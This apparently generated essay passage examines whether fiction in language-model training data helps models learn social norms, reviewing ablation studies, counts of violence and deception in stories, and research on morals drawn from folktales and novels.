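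A simpler explanation is that the second model had more practice with these words, because novels use "you" and "want" constantly and Wikipedia rarely does. The list also includes "scorer", the euro sign and the pound sign, which a better grasp of character would not explain. Some of the gain probably comes from learning how quoted speech sounds, since "wouldn't" and "couldn't" appeared in the test articles only inside quotation marks. The model may still have got better at following people through a text, but better prediction of pronouns is weak evidence of that.

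Roland and So also had the models generate sentences by blanking out and refilling words hundreds of times, and read a sample of fifty. The Wikipedia-only model wrote about elections, birds' nests and chart positions. About half of the sentences from the model with novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters thought or did. Novels supplied only a quarter of that model's training words, though more than a quarter of its training sentences, because their sentences are shorter. In one of the sentences it generated, a speaker interrupts another to ask "wait. our man died?" Roland and So read this as a character updating a belief mid-conversation. That is a generous reading of a garbled line, but Wikipedia contains few exchanges like it.

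### Which passages taught the most

To see what the novels had contributed, Roland and So took 50,000 passages from novels they had kept out of training and ranked them by how much better the model trained with fiction predicted them than the model trained without it. They then read the top-ranked passage by each of fifty authors.

All fifty passages had more than one character, and the characters were talking, thinking or touching each other. Nearly all came from a turning point in the story, such as a fight, a sex scene, a first meeting or the discovery of a clue, and involved conflict between characters or relief from it. Nearly all included at least one man and one woman. Men were slightly more common, but Roland and So think the balance matters less than how men and women exert power over each other at moments of crisis.

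In Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*, Mia is in hospital after a car accident and has told Sean to go home and rest. He clenches his jaw, which she takes to mean that he wants to argue, but he gives in and offers to come back with dinner. The passage links an expression to an intention, then shows him acting against that intention. Psychologists test whether people can read expressions by showing them photographs of eyes, but this passage gives the answer along with the expression. Thousands of such passages could plausibly teach a model what a clenched jaw means.

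It is harder to say how much we can conclude from the pattern. The ranking favours the passages that Wikipedia prepares a model for least, so a quarrel between lovers was always likely to rank above a description of a harbour. Roland and So report no comparison with randomly chosen passages from the same books, which matters because self-published romances and thrillers contain plenty of conflict throughout. Another reader might also have sorted the fifty passages differently.

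Wikipedia is an easy comparison to beat because it contains so little conversation. A model that had already trained on Reddit would probably have learned less from the novels. BERT is also old and small, with about 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The 2 billion words are less than a thousandth of what Olmo 3 used in pretraining. Larger models with more data may learn the same things from other sources, or they may learn subtler things from novels that BERT was too small to learn.

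Most importantly for the question of norms, Roland and So tested prediction, not judgement. They didn't ask either model whether Sean was right to leave. Their results make it plausible that novels help a model represent people who want things from each other, but don't show whether this helps it tell considerate behaviour from selfish behaviour.

### Tests of social common sense

Other ablations used larger models and standard tests. The most relevant test is Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. For example, a question might be about what someone who has just dropped dinner on the floor will want to do next. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing gets about 33 percent.

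In the best-known early study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the Pile, leaving out one of nine groups of sources each time. They tested every model on 27 sets of questions. The books group, which mixed novels with non-fiction, made up 7 percent of the text. Leaving it out lowered average performance by 2.7 percent and performance on the common-sense tests, which included Social IQa, by 6.5 percent. Only leaving out the general web crawl, which was almost four times as large, hurt performance more.

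When Longpre and colleagues left books out of the training data, common-sense scores fell only slightly more than when they left out biomedical papers (5.9 percent) or code and mathematics (5.8 percent). Little of the loss from leaving out books can therefore be due to how the books portray people. The model trained without books also did 1 percent better on questions about books.

In the same study, the model trained without books produced toxic text 6.2 percent less often but was 1.3 percent worse at identifying it. Books therefore seem to have made the model slightly better at recognising toxic text and somewhat more likely to produce it, which fits the distinction between recognising a norm and following it. "Toxic" here means whatever a classifier trained on online comments flags as profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit. That would include a good deal of harmless dialogue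 in novels, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean worse conduct.

A copyright lawsuit made public Meta's private experiments with training on books. According to dev.ua's *Court documents reveal Meta's secret experiments in AI training*, the company replaced part of the training data for its Llama models with books from LibGen. The blog newscontroller (2025) reports that adding fiction alone improved performance on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 6 percent, while a mixture of science, technology and fiction books improved it by 4.5 percent. It also reports gains of up to 5.5 percent on Social IQa, but does not tie that figure to fiction in particular.

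The BoolQ result would be the best evidence in fiction's favour if the test were dependable. Wettig and colleagues dropped it from their own evaluation because the scores made no sense. Their baseline model scored 63.8 percent, while a model trained on filtered data scored 54.4 despite doing better on average across the other tests. Their models were small, and BoolQ may work better with large ones, but answering yes-or-no questions correctly has little to do with understanding people.

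Wettig and colleagues' experiments with mixtures of web text are more informative. They trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of 24 formats, such as tutorials, news and creative writing, and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on chosen tests. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the predicted mixtures. One mixture was chosen to do well on both MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. This mixture contained far more tutorials and academic writing and almost no creative writing. The average score over nine tests rose from 51.6 to 53.4 percent, but the score on Social IQa fell from 49.9 to 47.4 percent, the only decline among the nine.

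This looks like the price of cutting fiction, until one compares it with the other mixtures and filters in the same study.

| Training mixture | Creative writing (% of text) | Comment sections (% of text) | Social IQa (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter favouring text like chatbot conversations | 5.4 | 12.4 | 50.7 |
| No change | 1.9 | 8.3 | 49.9 |
| Filter favouring educational pages | 1.3 | 4.4 | 47.9 |
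| Formats chosen for HellaSwag | 1.0 | 4.8 | 48.7 |
| Formats chosen for MMLU | 0.4 | 8.7 | 50.6 |
| Formats chosen for both | 0.3 | 6.2 | 47.4 |

The mixture for MMLU alone had almost as little creative writing as the mixture for both tests, yet its Social IQa score was slightly above the baseline. The share of comment sections, a format that includes discussion forums, matches the scores better than the share of creative writing does. With 24 formats and only six models, some format was bound to match by chance, and the two filters also changed which pages were kept within each format. The idea that comment sections help is therefore only a hunch, but a reasonable one. People on forums describe quarrels with their in-laws at length and ask strangers what the other person meant, which may be closer to what Social IQa tests than most novels are.

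### Norwegian novels on their own

The most direct test of fiction in a fairly large model comes from Norway, where the culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors whose work goes into AI training. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words, without any copyrighted books or newspapers from publishers. They then trained copies of it further, each on one kind of text. The fiction copy trained on 117,319 books, about 5.3 billion words.

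Adding fiction lowered the total score across nine skills by 1.4 percent, while adding non-fiction books raised it by 3.2 percent and newspapers by 6.4 percent. The paper calls fiction the only addition that did harm. But in its detailed scores, translated books also lowered the total, by about 1.1 percent, and many of those books are presumably novels.

| Skill (score out of 100) | Before | Fiction | Non-fiction books | Newspapers |
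|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is favourable | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |
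| Variety and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |

Several of the losses have little to do with fiction. Reading comprehension and summarisation got worse with all three kinds of text, and non-fiction hurt comprehension more than novels did. The likely cause is the training method, because models tend to lose skills that further training doesn't exercise. The extra training ran to about 40 billion tokens, so the fiction copy was trained on the same novels several times, with no other text mixed in. A developer who mixed these novels into ordinary pretraining might get different results.

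Fairness and truthfulness are the part of the evaluation closest to social norms. The fairness questions test for bias about race, religion, gender, age and similar traits, and the truthfulness questions test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Training on fiction lowered the combined score by 5.5 points, but training on newspapers lowered it by the same amount. Since newspapers are meant to be factual, the invented content of fiction may not be the reason for the drop. It is also unclear from the combined score whether the model became more biased, more likely to repeat misconceptions, or both.

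Fiction did best on variety, where it outperformed every other addition. It also raised common-sense scores by 1.5 points, while translated books raised them by 3.5, the most of any addition. The common-sense questions cover everyday knowledge in general, not social situations in particular. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so a difference of a point or two may be noise.

de la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their tests weren't designed for fiction and call for new ones on matters such as understanding a plot. Their evaluation included a test of where commas go in Norwegian, but none of moral judgement or theory of mind.

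Two further results suggest that books matter less for current commercial models than for models like BERT. When the Norwegian team trained models from scratch, adding copyrighted books and newspapers to the training data raised the total score by 6.7 percent. When they started from Mistral 7B, which had already trained on a great deal of mostly English text, the gain was 0.6 percent. Mistral may have gained less because it had already trained on similar books, but its makers haven't published its training data. Post-training the from-scratch models on nearly 5,000 examples of instructions and good answers also reduced the advantage, to 2.9 percent. The team did not post-train the fiction copy, so nobody knows whether its gains and losses would have survived.

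None of these ablations tested moral judgement or directly tested theory of mind. Social IQa comes closest, but no published score on it isolates the effect of fiction. A better experiment would add novels to an ordinary web mixture for one model and the same number of words of memoirs or forum threads for another, then test both on what characters believe and how people would judge their conduct. At 1.4 billion parameters, training each model would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars in chip rental, since Wettig and colleagues' models of that size each took 183 hours on a single high-end chip. But models that small get only about half of the Social IQa questions right, and they might fail harder questions about belief and blame regardless of their training data. A convincing test would probably need models at least as large as the Norwegian ones, where the extra training on fiction alone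 took about 7,500 hours of chip time.

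## How often fiction shows conflict, deception and wrongdoing

Testing the claim that fiction overrepresents conflict, deception and transgression requires a ratio, the rate of an event in fiction divided by its rate in whatever fiction is being compared with. A ratio of 5 means the event is five times as common in fiction, and a ratio below 1 means fiction underrepresents it.

The ratio of wrongdoing in fiction to wrongdoing elsewhere depends on the unit and on whether fiction is compared with real life, the news or all non-fiction. Researchers can count killings, for example, per character, per plot or per thousand words. A long novel with a single murder has a high rate per plot but a very low rate per thousand words. These choices can change the ratio from several hundred to about 1.

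### How people die in novels

For *Why people die in novels*, Morin, Acerbi and Sobchuk (2019) used Wikipedia's plot summaries of 744 twentieth-century American novels. They took one book per author and left out books for children and young adults. For each summary, they counted characters, deaths and causes of death. In the 489 novels with at least one death, killings other than war deaths and suicides made up 44 percent of deaths on average. This was 5.5 times the 1990 share among real Americans aged 15 to 49, which was 8 percent. Without thrillers, crime novels, war stories, science fiction and fantasy, the share in novels was 27 percent, or 3.4 times the real one.

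The ratio is far higher when it compares a character's chance of being killed within a year with a real person's. Morin and colleagues estimated this from 180 novels whose plots seemed to cover a year or less. In the general fiction among them, 6,233 of every 100,000 characters were killed, or about one in 16. The real rate was 15 per 100,000, so the ratio is about 416.

Both ratios can be right because they measure different things. Characters in general fiction were about 93 times as likely as real people to die from any cause in a given year, and their deaths were about 4.5 times as likely to be killings. Multiplying the two shows that characters were roughly 416 times as likely to be killed in a given year, whereas comparing shares of deaths gives only the 4.5.

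| What is counted | Novels | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings per 100,000 a year, all novels | 10,909 | 15 (US adults) | 727 |
| Killings per 100,000 a year, general fiction | 6,233 | 15 (US adults) | 416 |
| Killings as a share of deaths, all novels | 44% | 8% (US adults) | 5.5 |
| Killings as a share of deaths, general fiction | 27% | 8% (US adults) | 3.4 |
| Words about killing, suicide and war | – | Private letters and diaries | about 1 |

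The yearly figures are rough. Plot summaries leave out most minor characters, who usually survive, so death rates calculated from summaries are too high. Thrillers and other violent genres also made up 43 percent of the 180 short-plot novels, compared with 21 percent of the full sample, so the general fiction figure is the better guide. Morin and colleagues say only that characters are a hundred times as likely to be killed as real people, which is close to their lowest plausible rate for novels divided by the highest rate they found for any real country.

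The last row of the table compares 811 novels by English-speaking women with 10,810 letters and diary entries by American women, none of them meant for publication. The researchers had predicted that words about killing, suicide and war would be more common in the novels, but they found no such difference, and if anything the novels had slightly fewer of these words. One of the researchers then checked the passages in the letters and diaries that contained such words. More than three quarters referred to actual killers, executions or wars, rather than to figures of speech or something the writer had read.

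The result shows that people writing privately about their own lives also dwell on violent death, though the letter writers didn't necessarily see as many murders as novelists invented. The word list included "war", and many of the women must have had relatives in a war, since the documents date from 1675 to 1953. The novels were also old, and nearly a quarter were for children, so a collection of modern thrillers would probably score higher.

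Morin and colleagues avoided newspapers because journalists may choose and tell events much as novelists do. Nobody seems to have measured killings in fiction and in the news in the same unit, so it is unknown which has them more often, and it could well be the news. Killings are probably more common in fiction than in non-fiction as a whole, since most recipes, product pages and tutorials don't mention killing.

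### Violence on screen

Soap operas allow a fairer count per character than plot summaries do, because they follow the same people for years, including uneventful years. *Death rates of characters in soap operas on British television* (Crayford, Hooper and Evans, 1997) compared deaths in two series with the number expected among real people of the same ages. From 1985 to 1997, characters in *EastEnders* died at 7.7 times the expected rate, and characters in *Coronation Street* at 3.5 times. Insurance figures suggested that Formula One drivers were safer than *EastEnders* characters. Both ratios are far below the 93 for novels, perhaps partly because the soap opera figures include uneventful years.

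Crayford and colleagues also looked at causes of death in four soap operas. External causes, such as murders, suicides, overdoses and accidents, accounted for 64 percent of deaths, 20 times the 3.2 percent for the whole United Kingdom. But most real people die old, usually of disease, and soap characters tend to die young. When the researchers matched for age and sex, the ratio fell to 2.7. The article came out just before Christmas and is partly a joke, but the drop from 20 to 2.7 shows how misleading a comparison can be when it ignores age and sex.

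Another half-joking December article, *CARTOONS KILL* (Colman, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2014), compared 45 popular animated films for children with 90 popular dramas for adults. An important character died on screen in two thirds of the animated films and half of the dramas. At any given point in a film, the risk of a first such death was about 2.5 times as high in the animated films, and the risk of a first such death by murder was 2.8 times as high. The murder estimate is very uncertain (interval 1.02 to 7.58). The study compared the animated films only with other fiction, not with real life, and it left out adult action and adventure films. Colman and colleagues counted only the first death in each film, so the dramas could have had more deaths in total.

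The longest-running counts of television violence come from a project led by the communication researcher George Gerbner, which defined violence as hurting or killing someone, or credibly threatening to. The project's *Trends in Network Television Drama and Viewer Conceptions of Social Reality, 1967-1979* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) drew on 1,674 programmes and 4,785 major characters. *Violence Profile 1967 Through 1988-89* (Gerbner and Signorielli, 1990) reported little change over 22 years. More than 70 percent of American prime-time programmes contained violence, at a rate of five or six acts an hour. About half of the characters committed violence, and 10 percent committed murder.

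By a crude estimate from the murder figure, television characters were about 20 times as likely to commit murder on screen as real people are between the ages of 15 and 49. At 15 killings a year per 100,000 people, about 0.5 percent of people would be killed over those 35 years, and the estimate assumes roughly one killer for each victim.

The count of all violent acts is harder to interpret because the definition of violence includes fantasy and slapstick. Children's weekend programmes had more than 25 acts of humorous violence an hour. A cartoon cat running into a frying pan counts as much as a realistic beating, though it surely shows less about how people treat each other.

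The largest study by number of works is *Trends of Violence in Movies over the Past Half Century* (Fotouhi, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025), which used the dialogue of 166,534 English-language films released from 1970 to 2020 (Gardiner, *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased*, University of Pennsylvania). A program searched the films' subtitles for verbs such as "kill" and "murder". It counted statements like "She killed him" but not questions, denials, passive sentences or sentences with other violent verbs such as "stab" and "shoot".

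*The words in movies are shifting, and it's not good news* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the share of verbs in film dialogue that refer to killing grew to 1.7 times its earlier level. Brad Bushman, one of the researchers, said that this was more than ten times the increase in English overall and concluded that films depict a far more violent world than the real one. His conclusion is probably true, but it doesn't follow from the trend, which measures how often characters talk about killing, not how often they or real people kill.

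In the same study, only 6.97 percent of the films had any dialogue that met the criteria, which suggests that violence is less widespread in films than one might think. That figure seems low given how often film characters threaten to kill each other, and it may partly reflect how strictly the program matched verbs to speakers.

Other studies find more violence because of how they choose films. *This is the End* (van Krieken and Das, 2024) found that most deaths in 60 popular films involved violent attacks, but the films were found by searching for the keyword "death", and half of them were action films. It also cites an earlier study that counted 857 scenes related to death in 65 hit or Oscar-nominated films from 1980 to 1994, or about 13 per film. Most of these scenes involved attacks, and deaths from illness were rare.

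Genres differ a great deal in how much death and violence they show. About a third of the novels that Morin and colleagues examined had no deaths in their summaries, as did roughly half of the science fiction novels. Nearly 30 percent of the prime-time programmes in Gerbner's counts had no violence. Researchers who continued those counts to 2015 found that violence fell in the 1990s, when sitcoms took up more of the schedule, and rose again in the 2010s. The average therefore depends heavily on which fiction a collection contains. A model trained on self-published romances could get a very different picture of violence from one trained on public-domain classics.

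There is good evidence that fiction overrepresents violence compared with real life. The ratio of fictional to real violence is at least 3 in most of these comparisons and far higher in some. It is unclear whether fiction is also more violent than the other text a model trains on, and the one direct comparison with private writing found no difference.

### Conflict

Conflict is harder to count than killing because it includes any case where two characters want things that can't both happen, from a civil war to a disagreement about where to eat.

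In *The Narrative Arc*, Boyd, Blackburn and Pennebaker (2020) used word counts to look for a common structure in about 40,000 novels, film scripts and other stories. They also analysed about 20,000 factual texts, including science journalism, TED talks and Supreme Court opinions. According to the review *Stories in Action*, one of their measures, "cognitive tension", regularly starts low in stories, builds and peaks in the middle.

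Cognitive tension is only partly a measure of conflict. *Songs tell a story*, which applied the method to lyrics, explains that it is the frequency of words such as "believe", "alternatives" and "deciding". A character agonising over a wedding cake would raise the score, but a fistfight described without such words would not. The pattern also shows only when in a story these words become more common, not how much conflict stories contain compared with life or factual writing.

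No study appears to have counted conflicts in fiction and in daily life by the same definition. Fiction very likely overrepresents feuds, betrayals and custody battles, although nobody has measured by how much. It might overrepresent conflict in general less than people expect, and could easily not overrepresent it at all. Families with small children can have several disputes in a single morning, and a novelist would leave out most of them. Stories probably exaggerate how serious conflicts are more than how many there are.

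### Lies and broken promises

Good counts of deception are scarce. Bressler (2014), in *Lying in Familial Relationships as Portrayed in Domestic Sitcoms Since the Recession*, recorded 589 lies in 84 episodes of sitcoms from Disney-owned companies, about seven per episode.

For comparison, Serota and colleagues (2010) cite a diary study in which 77 students reported an average of 1.96 lies a day and 70 people from the local community reported 0.97. If an episode covers one day and six characters share its seven lies, each character tells about 1.2 lies a day. This is between those two averages, so the ratio of fictional to real lying is about 1.

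Per minute, however, the characters lie roughly 25 to 50 times as often as someone who tells one or two lies in a 16-hour day. That person would average only 0.02 to 0.05 lies in the 22 minutes or so that a sitcom episode lasts. The rates differ because the episode leaves out the hours in which the characters sleep, work and watch television. A language model is trained on the edited version too, so the rate per page may matter more than the rate per day in the story. A fair comparison would then be with other edited text, such as memoirs, but nobody seems to have made it.

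People also differ in how often they lie, which an average doesn't show. When Serota and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults, 60 percent said they had told no lies in the previous 24 hours. A family in which everyone lies every day would therefore be unusual, even if its average number of lies per person were normal. But people may forget or hide their own lies, whereas a researcher watching a sitcom can count every lie the audience is meant to notice.

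Most everyday lies are white lies, so if characters mostly lie for their own benefit, fiction could overrepresent selfish lies even if it doesn't overrepresent lying overall. *Lying in prime time* (1992) found that sitcom characters lied mainly out of self-interest, while a study of television families found that lies to spare others were the most common. The two studies looked at different programmes, and neither result is strong evidence about novels.

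Older stories contain plenty of deception. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Motif Index of German Secular Narratives*, a catalogue of recurring story elements, has a chapter on deception whose divisions include deceptive bargains, escapes, seductions, disguises and deceivers who fall into their own traps. The catalogue shows how many kinds of deception storytellers have used, but not how often they used them.

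There seems to be no published count of broken promises in fiction. The most useful count would record what share of their promises characters break, since a model learns what usually follows in a given situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that characters in 1,000 novels made 5,000 promises and broke 2,000 of them, while real people broke 10 percent of theirs. The characters would then break promises at four times the real rate, however rarely promises came up in the novels.

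The counts of violence don't use this unit either. They record how many characters kill, but not how many had a motive and an opportunity to kill and didn't. For example, if thirty people in a novel hate the victim and one of them kills him, the count includes the murder but not the 29 people who held back.

A reasonable guess is that fiction contains more lies per page than most non-fiction. The evidence doesn't show that characters lie more per day than real people, or that they're more likely than real people to lie when they have a reason to.

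### Why stories select for trouble

One explanation is that people pay more attention to bad news, and to news about other people, whether or not it is true. In *The ordeal simulation hypothesis*, an essay about the study of deaths in novels, Acerbi discusses the old rule that "man bites dog" is news and "dog bites man" is not. People usually take this to mean that rare events make better stories. Acerbi points out that both events are bad, and that nobody thinks to mention a dog winning the lottery.

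A taste for bad news makes sense if ignoring a real danger does more harm than worrying about a false one. But as Morin and colleagues note, this explains why people pay attention to warnings they might believe. Readers don't expect the murderer in a novel to attack them, so their interest in fictional threats needs another explanation.

Their own hypothesis was that people enjoy stories because stories let them rehearse ordeals, meaning events that are too rare or dangerous to learn from by experience but in which a quick and sensible reaction helps. An attack qualifies, but an infection doesn't, because there may be little left to do by the time someone notices it. The hypothesis predicts that stories will exaggerate killings more than natural deaths. They did in general fiction, where the yearly rate of natural deaths was about 44 times the real one, compared with 416 times for killings.

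The psychologist Daniel Nettle offers a different explanation that makes much the same prediction. Gossip about a real murder is useful because the killer might live nearby. An invented murder has no such use, so a storyteller has to compensate with more extreme events. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with the letters and diaries. If violent death had a special role in fiction, it should have appeared more often in novels than in private writing.

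Plots also need things to go wrong. *This simple narrative element can predict a story's popularity, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes an analysis of 30,000 stories in which those with more frequent and larger reversals of fortune tended to be more successful. The researchers measured reversals by changes in emotional tone, so a reversal needn't involve violence or wrongdoing. But in a story with many reversals, a character's luck has to get worse repeatedly, and an enemy or a lie is an easy way to make that happen.

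Death also helps writers end a story. In the films that van Krieken and Das studied, the most important event related to death tended to come in the last quarter, where it can resolve the plot, for example by stopping a villain.

Amir Tohidi, who worked on the study of film dialogue, told Gardiner that studios also compete for attention by using whatever hooks audiences, and that they exploit violence most consistently. Writers who want to keep people reading have a similar incentive, though they can use a family secret instead of violence.

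### What stories leave out

Fiction tends to give little space to things that go smoothly. A novel may spend half a sentence on a neighbour who feeds the cat as he promised, but a chapter on one who forgets. It is just as hard to build a plot around courts that decide routine cases correctly, banks that return people's money or colleagues who do their share. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this ordinary, reliable behaviour fiction omits.

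Deaths are a partial measure of how often fiction shows conflict and wrongdoing. In the novels that Morin and colleagues examined, natural causes (those other than violence and accidents) accounted for about 35 percent of deaths, compared with about 63 percent among real adults under 50. Characters still died of natural causes far more often per year than real people do.

Fiction can also make life look better than it is. *Epidemiology and prognosis of coma in daytime television dramas* (Casarett, Fishman and colleagues) followed 64 characters in American soap operas who fell into a coma. Fifty-seven of them (89 percent) recovered fully, a much higher rate than among real patients. Someone who learned about life from these programmes would be too hopeful about comas and, because of the crime in them, might be too fearful of strangers.

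Counts of violent acts leave out most of what characters do for each other. If a woman fights off a kidnapper to save a child, the count includes the blows but not the rescue. Two films with the same number of violent acts could differ greatly in how much courage, loyalty or forgiveness they show. Van Krieken and Das found that deaths in the films they studied often led to growth, reconciliation or someone being saved, which a count of deaths would not show.

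Routine cooperation is also easy to overlook because it happens in the background. Even in crime novels, people probably pay for things far more often than they steal them. The detective in a murder mystery buys a train ticket, asks a stranger for directions and eats at a restaurant, where the waiter brings the right change. Each of these acts takes a few words, while the murder takes up most of the book, so a count by pages would make the characters look much worse than a count by acts.

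## Showing an act and approving of it

The main objection to counting transgressions in fiction is that a story showing a betrayal may teach that betrayal is wrong. *Macbeth* contains many murders, yet few people leave the theatre thinking better of murder. A model could therefore train on a great deal of fictional crime and still learn sound norms about crime.

Counting how often characters do something leaves out what a story shows about the consequences and about how the narrator and other characters judge the act. Suppose Anna keeps a wallet she found. She might pay her rent with the money and forget about it, or her sister might stop speaking to her. The narrator might call her lucky or a thief. A model is trained to predict all of this text, so it gets practice at predicting what people do, what happens to them afterwards and what others think of them.

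In fiction, the consequences of an act often don't match the story's judgement of it. A nurse in a novel who reports a dangerous surgeon may lose her job, and the narrator may admire her more for it. A reader who took every misfortune for a punishment would conclude that she should have kept quiet. *Moral Stories* (2020), a dataset for testing how models reason about conduct, separates judgement from consequences by giving every story seven sentences. One states a norm, and two describe the situation and what a character wants. The other four describe a moral and an immoral way of getting it, each with its likely effect. Novels don't label these parts, and the judgement may come hundreds of pages after the act or not at all.

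### Four hard cases

When a thief goes to prison and the narrator approves, a reader could still conclude that stealing is wrong, that it isn't worth the risk, or that the thief should have been more careful. The moral is clearer if the thief feels guilty or if the story also follows his victim. A model may also never see the theft and the arrest together. Olmo 3 took in about 6,000 words at a time during pretraining, so a theft in chapter 2 and an arrest in chapter 30 would appear in separate passages. A model may therefore learn more about crime and punishment from a short fable than from a long novel.

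Tricksters are harder, because people often admire them. *Folktales as indigenous pedagogic tools for educating school children* reports tales that Nso parents in Cameroon tell their children. One parent teaches wisdom with a favourite tale about a rice farmer who catches the birds eating his crop by lying down with an animal's intestines on his stomach and pretending to be dead. Another tale, which a parent uses to warn against lying, is about a tortoise who lies to the *fon*, or king, to win favours and ends up in the palace prison. The farmer fools birds to save his rice, while the tortoise fools his king for gain. To learn the norm, a model has to notice whom the character deceives and why, which a count of deceptions would miss.

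Readers should reject the judgements of an unreliable narrator. Humbert Humbert, who narrates Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, describes his abuse of a child as a love affair. A model that learned what people think of an act from the words around it would learn the wrong judgement from his account. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models on identifying such narrators, using labelled snippets of fiction and then everyday text, and found the task very difficult. Newer models may well do better, but they would need to identify these narrators during training, when nobody tells them to look for them.

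The hardest case for the objection is a romance that rewards coercion. Suppose a man keeps turning up at a woman's door after she has told him to stop. She gives in, they marry, and the narrator presents his persistence as proof of love. The outcome, the heroine's feelings and the narrator's tone all favour the man. Many readers enjoy such a story as a fantasy but would call the police if it happened to them. The book doesn't include that judgement, so a model could learn it only from other texts, such as reviews or advice columns.

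### Tricksters and trust

Folklore provides the best evidence that the treatment of wrongdoing matters, not just its frequency. In *Folklore*, Michalopoulos and Xue (2019) used a catalogue of 2,564 motifs, which are episodes or images that recur in the oral traditions of 958 societies. They picked out 281 motifs with words such as "cheat" and "trick". About 15 online workers read each one and said whether the character behaves antisocially and whether the behaviour succeeds. The trickster succeeded in 46 percent of the 224 motifs with antisocial behaviour and failed or was punished in 36 percent. The rest left the outcome open.

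For each country, Michalopoulos and Xue then took the share of motifs in which tricksters fail and subtracted the share in which they don't clearly fail. This difference ranged from −11.3 percentage points in Togo to 4.2 in Bahrain. In countries where the difference was one standard deviation higher, people's trust in others was about 0.35 standard deviations higher.

The same pattern held among 6,554 children of immigrants in Europe, whose parents came from 117 countries. Among people living in the same country, those whose parents came from places where tricksters in stories usually fail were more trusting and had higher incomes.

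Michalopoulos and Xue's results on tales about contests and challenges support the point more directly. People were more willing to take risks in countries with more tales in which the hero succeeds at a challenge, and less willing in countries with more tales in which the challenge ends in disaster. The association depended on how the challenge turned out, which a simple count of such tales would have missed.

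These are correlations, and societies that are already trusting may prefer tales in which cheats fail. Comparing immigrants' children rules out some explanations, because the children live under the same laws, but their parents pass on habits and opinions as well as stories. The catalogue also records only whether a society has a motif, not how often people tell it. *The trickster's legacy* (Marigo and Weill, 2026) links folklore to firms' decisions about bribes, but this is also a correlation.

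The survey's trust question concerns whether most people can be trusted, not whether cheating is wrong. The study therefore suggests that people who hear about punished tricksters expect less cheating, but it doesn't show that they disapprove of it more strongly. If stories work this way, a tale about a cheat who fails may make listeners think better of other people, even though it gives them one more example of cheating.

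### Morals drawn by language models

People can read a few hundred motifs, but not tens of thousands of novels, so researchers have begun to use language models as readers. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had students and GPT-4 state the morals of 144 texts, including folktales, summaries of novels and films, personal stories from Reddit and political news. Three crowd workers per text then chose the most applicable moral from GPT-4's and two written by students. At least two of the three chose GPT-4's for 68 percent of the texts, compared with about 26 percent expected from random choices.

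However, all three workers made the same choice for only 27 percent of the texts. The students also disagreed. One folktale is about a king who suspects four men of stealing a camel, hears their defence and makes them his ministers. One student's moral was that a ruler must be just and another's was that intelligence will be rewarded, and both fit the story.

Hobson and colleagues then had GPT-4 draw morals from 1,760 folktales told by 54 cultural groups, and sorted the morals by similarity. The largest groups concerned ingenuity in hardship, love that overcomes obstacles, trickery and the downfall of the greedy. They also had GPT-4 complete the phrase "is bad behavior" for each tale, and the largest group of answers was about deception, revenge and jealousy. Because GPT-4 had to name a bad behaviour for every tale, it would have named one even for a tale that celebrates a liar or has no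 moral. The result is therefore consistent with folktales showing a lot of deception and mostly condemning it, but doesn't establish that they do.

The largest study of this kind on novels, *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs* (Piper, 2025), uses more than 9,000 Wikipedia plot summaries of novels from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Because a model's answer varies with the wording of the question, Piper assigned different prompts at random and looked for morals that tend to occur together. Piper presents the results as interpretation rather than as a fixed classification of what novels teach. That caution is sensible because summaries leave out most of the narrator's voice. A summary of *Lolita*, for example, will probably describe the abuse as abuse, so a model reading it doesn't need to recognize that Humbert's narration is misleading.

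Both studies use a model as the reader, which makes them weaker evidence of what human readers take from stories. Post-training pushes assistants towards decent-sounding answers, so GPT-4 may find kindness and courage in almost any story. It may also have learned the moral of a well-known story from reviews and study guides. Hobson and colleagues assume that the web contains many statements of stories' morals, which is partly why they thought a language model would suit the task.

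The results are more direct evidence about models. GPT-4 could connect a plot with a lesson that people found apt, which is a form of knowledge of injunctive norms. The results don't show whether it got this knowledge from novels.

*Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* provides some evidence from human storytelling. Researchers sorted 89 stories from seven forager societies by subject and found that about 70 percent concerned social behaviour. Elders of the Agta, in the Philippines, told them four tales, all of which conveyed norms about matters such as cooperation and equality between the sexes. Some showed characters suffering for breaking a norm. The elders normally told these tales to children and to each other, and thrillers are probably less instructive.

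### Attempts to teach machines with stories

The idea of using stories to teach machines values predates today's chatbots. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) introduced Quixote, a system by the computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison. They thought stories could take the place of a manual for how people should behave, since nobody has written one.

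Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, tested the Quixote system in a simulated bank robbery. Online workers wrote stories for the test, and Quixote turned them into a reward function, a rule that scores a program's actions. As Popular Science's *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?* explains, the program earned rewards for decisions that matched the good behaviour in the stories and penalties for decisions that went against it. The stories served as examples to follow, so the program didn't have to work out whether a narrator approved of an act, as it would have to with ordinary fiction.

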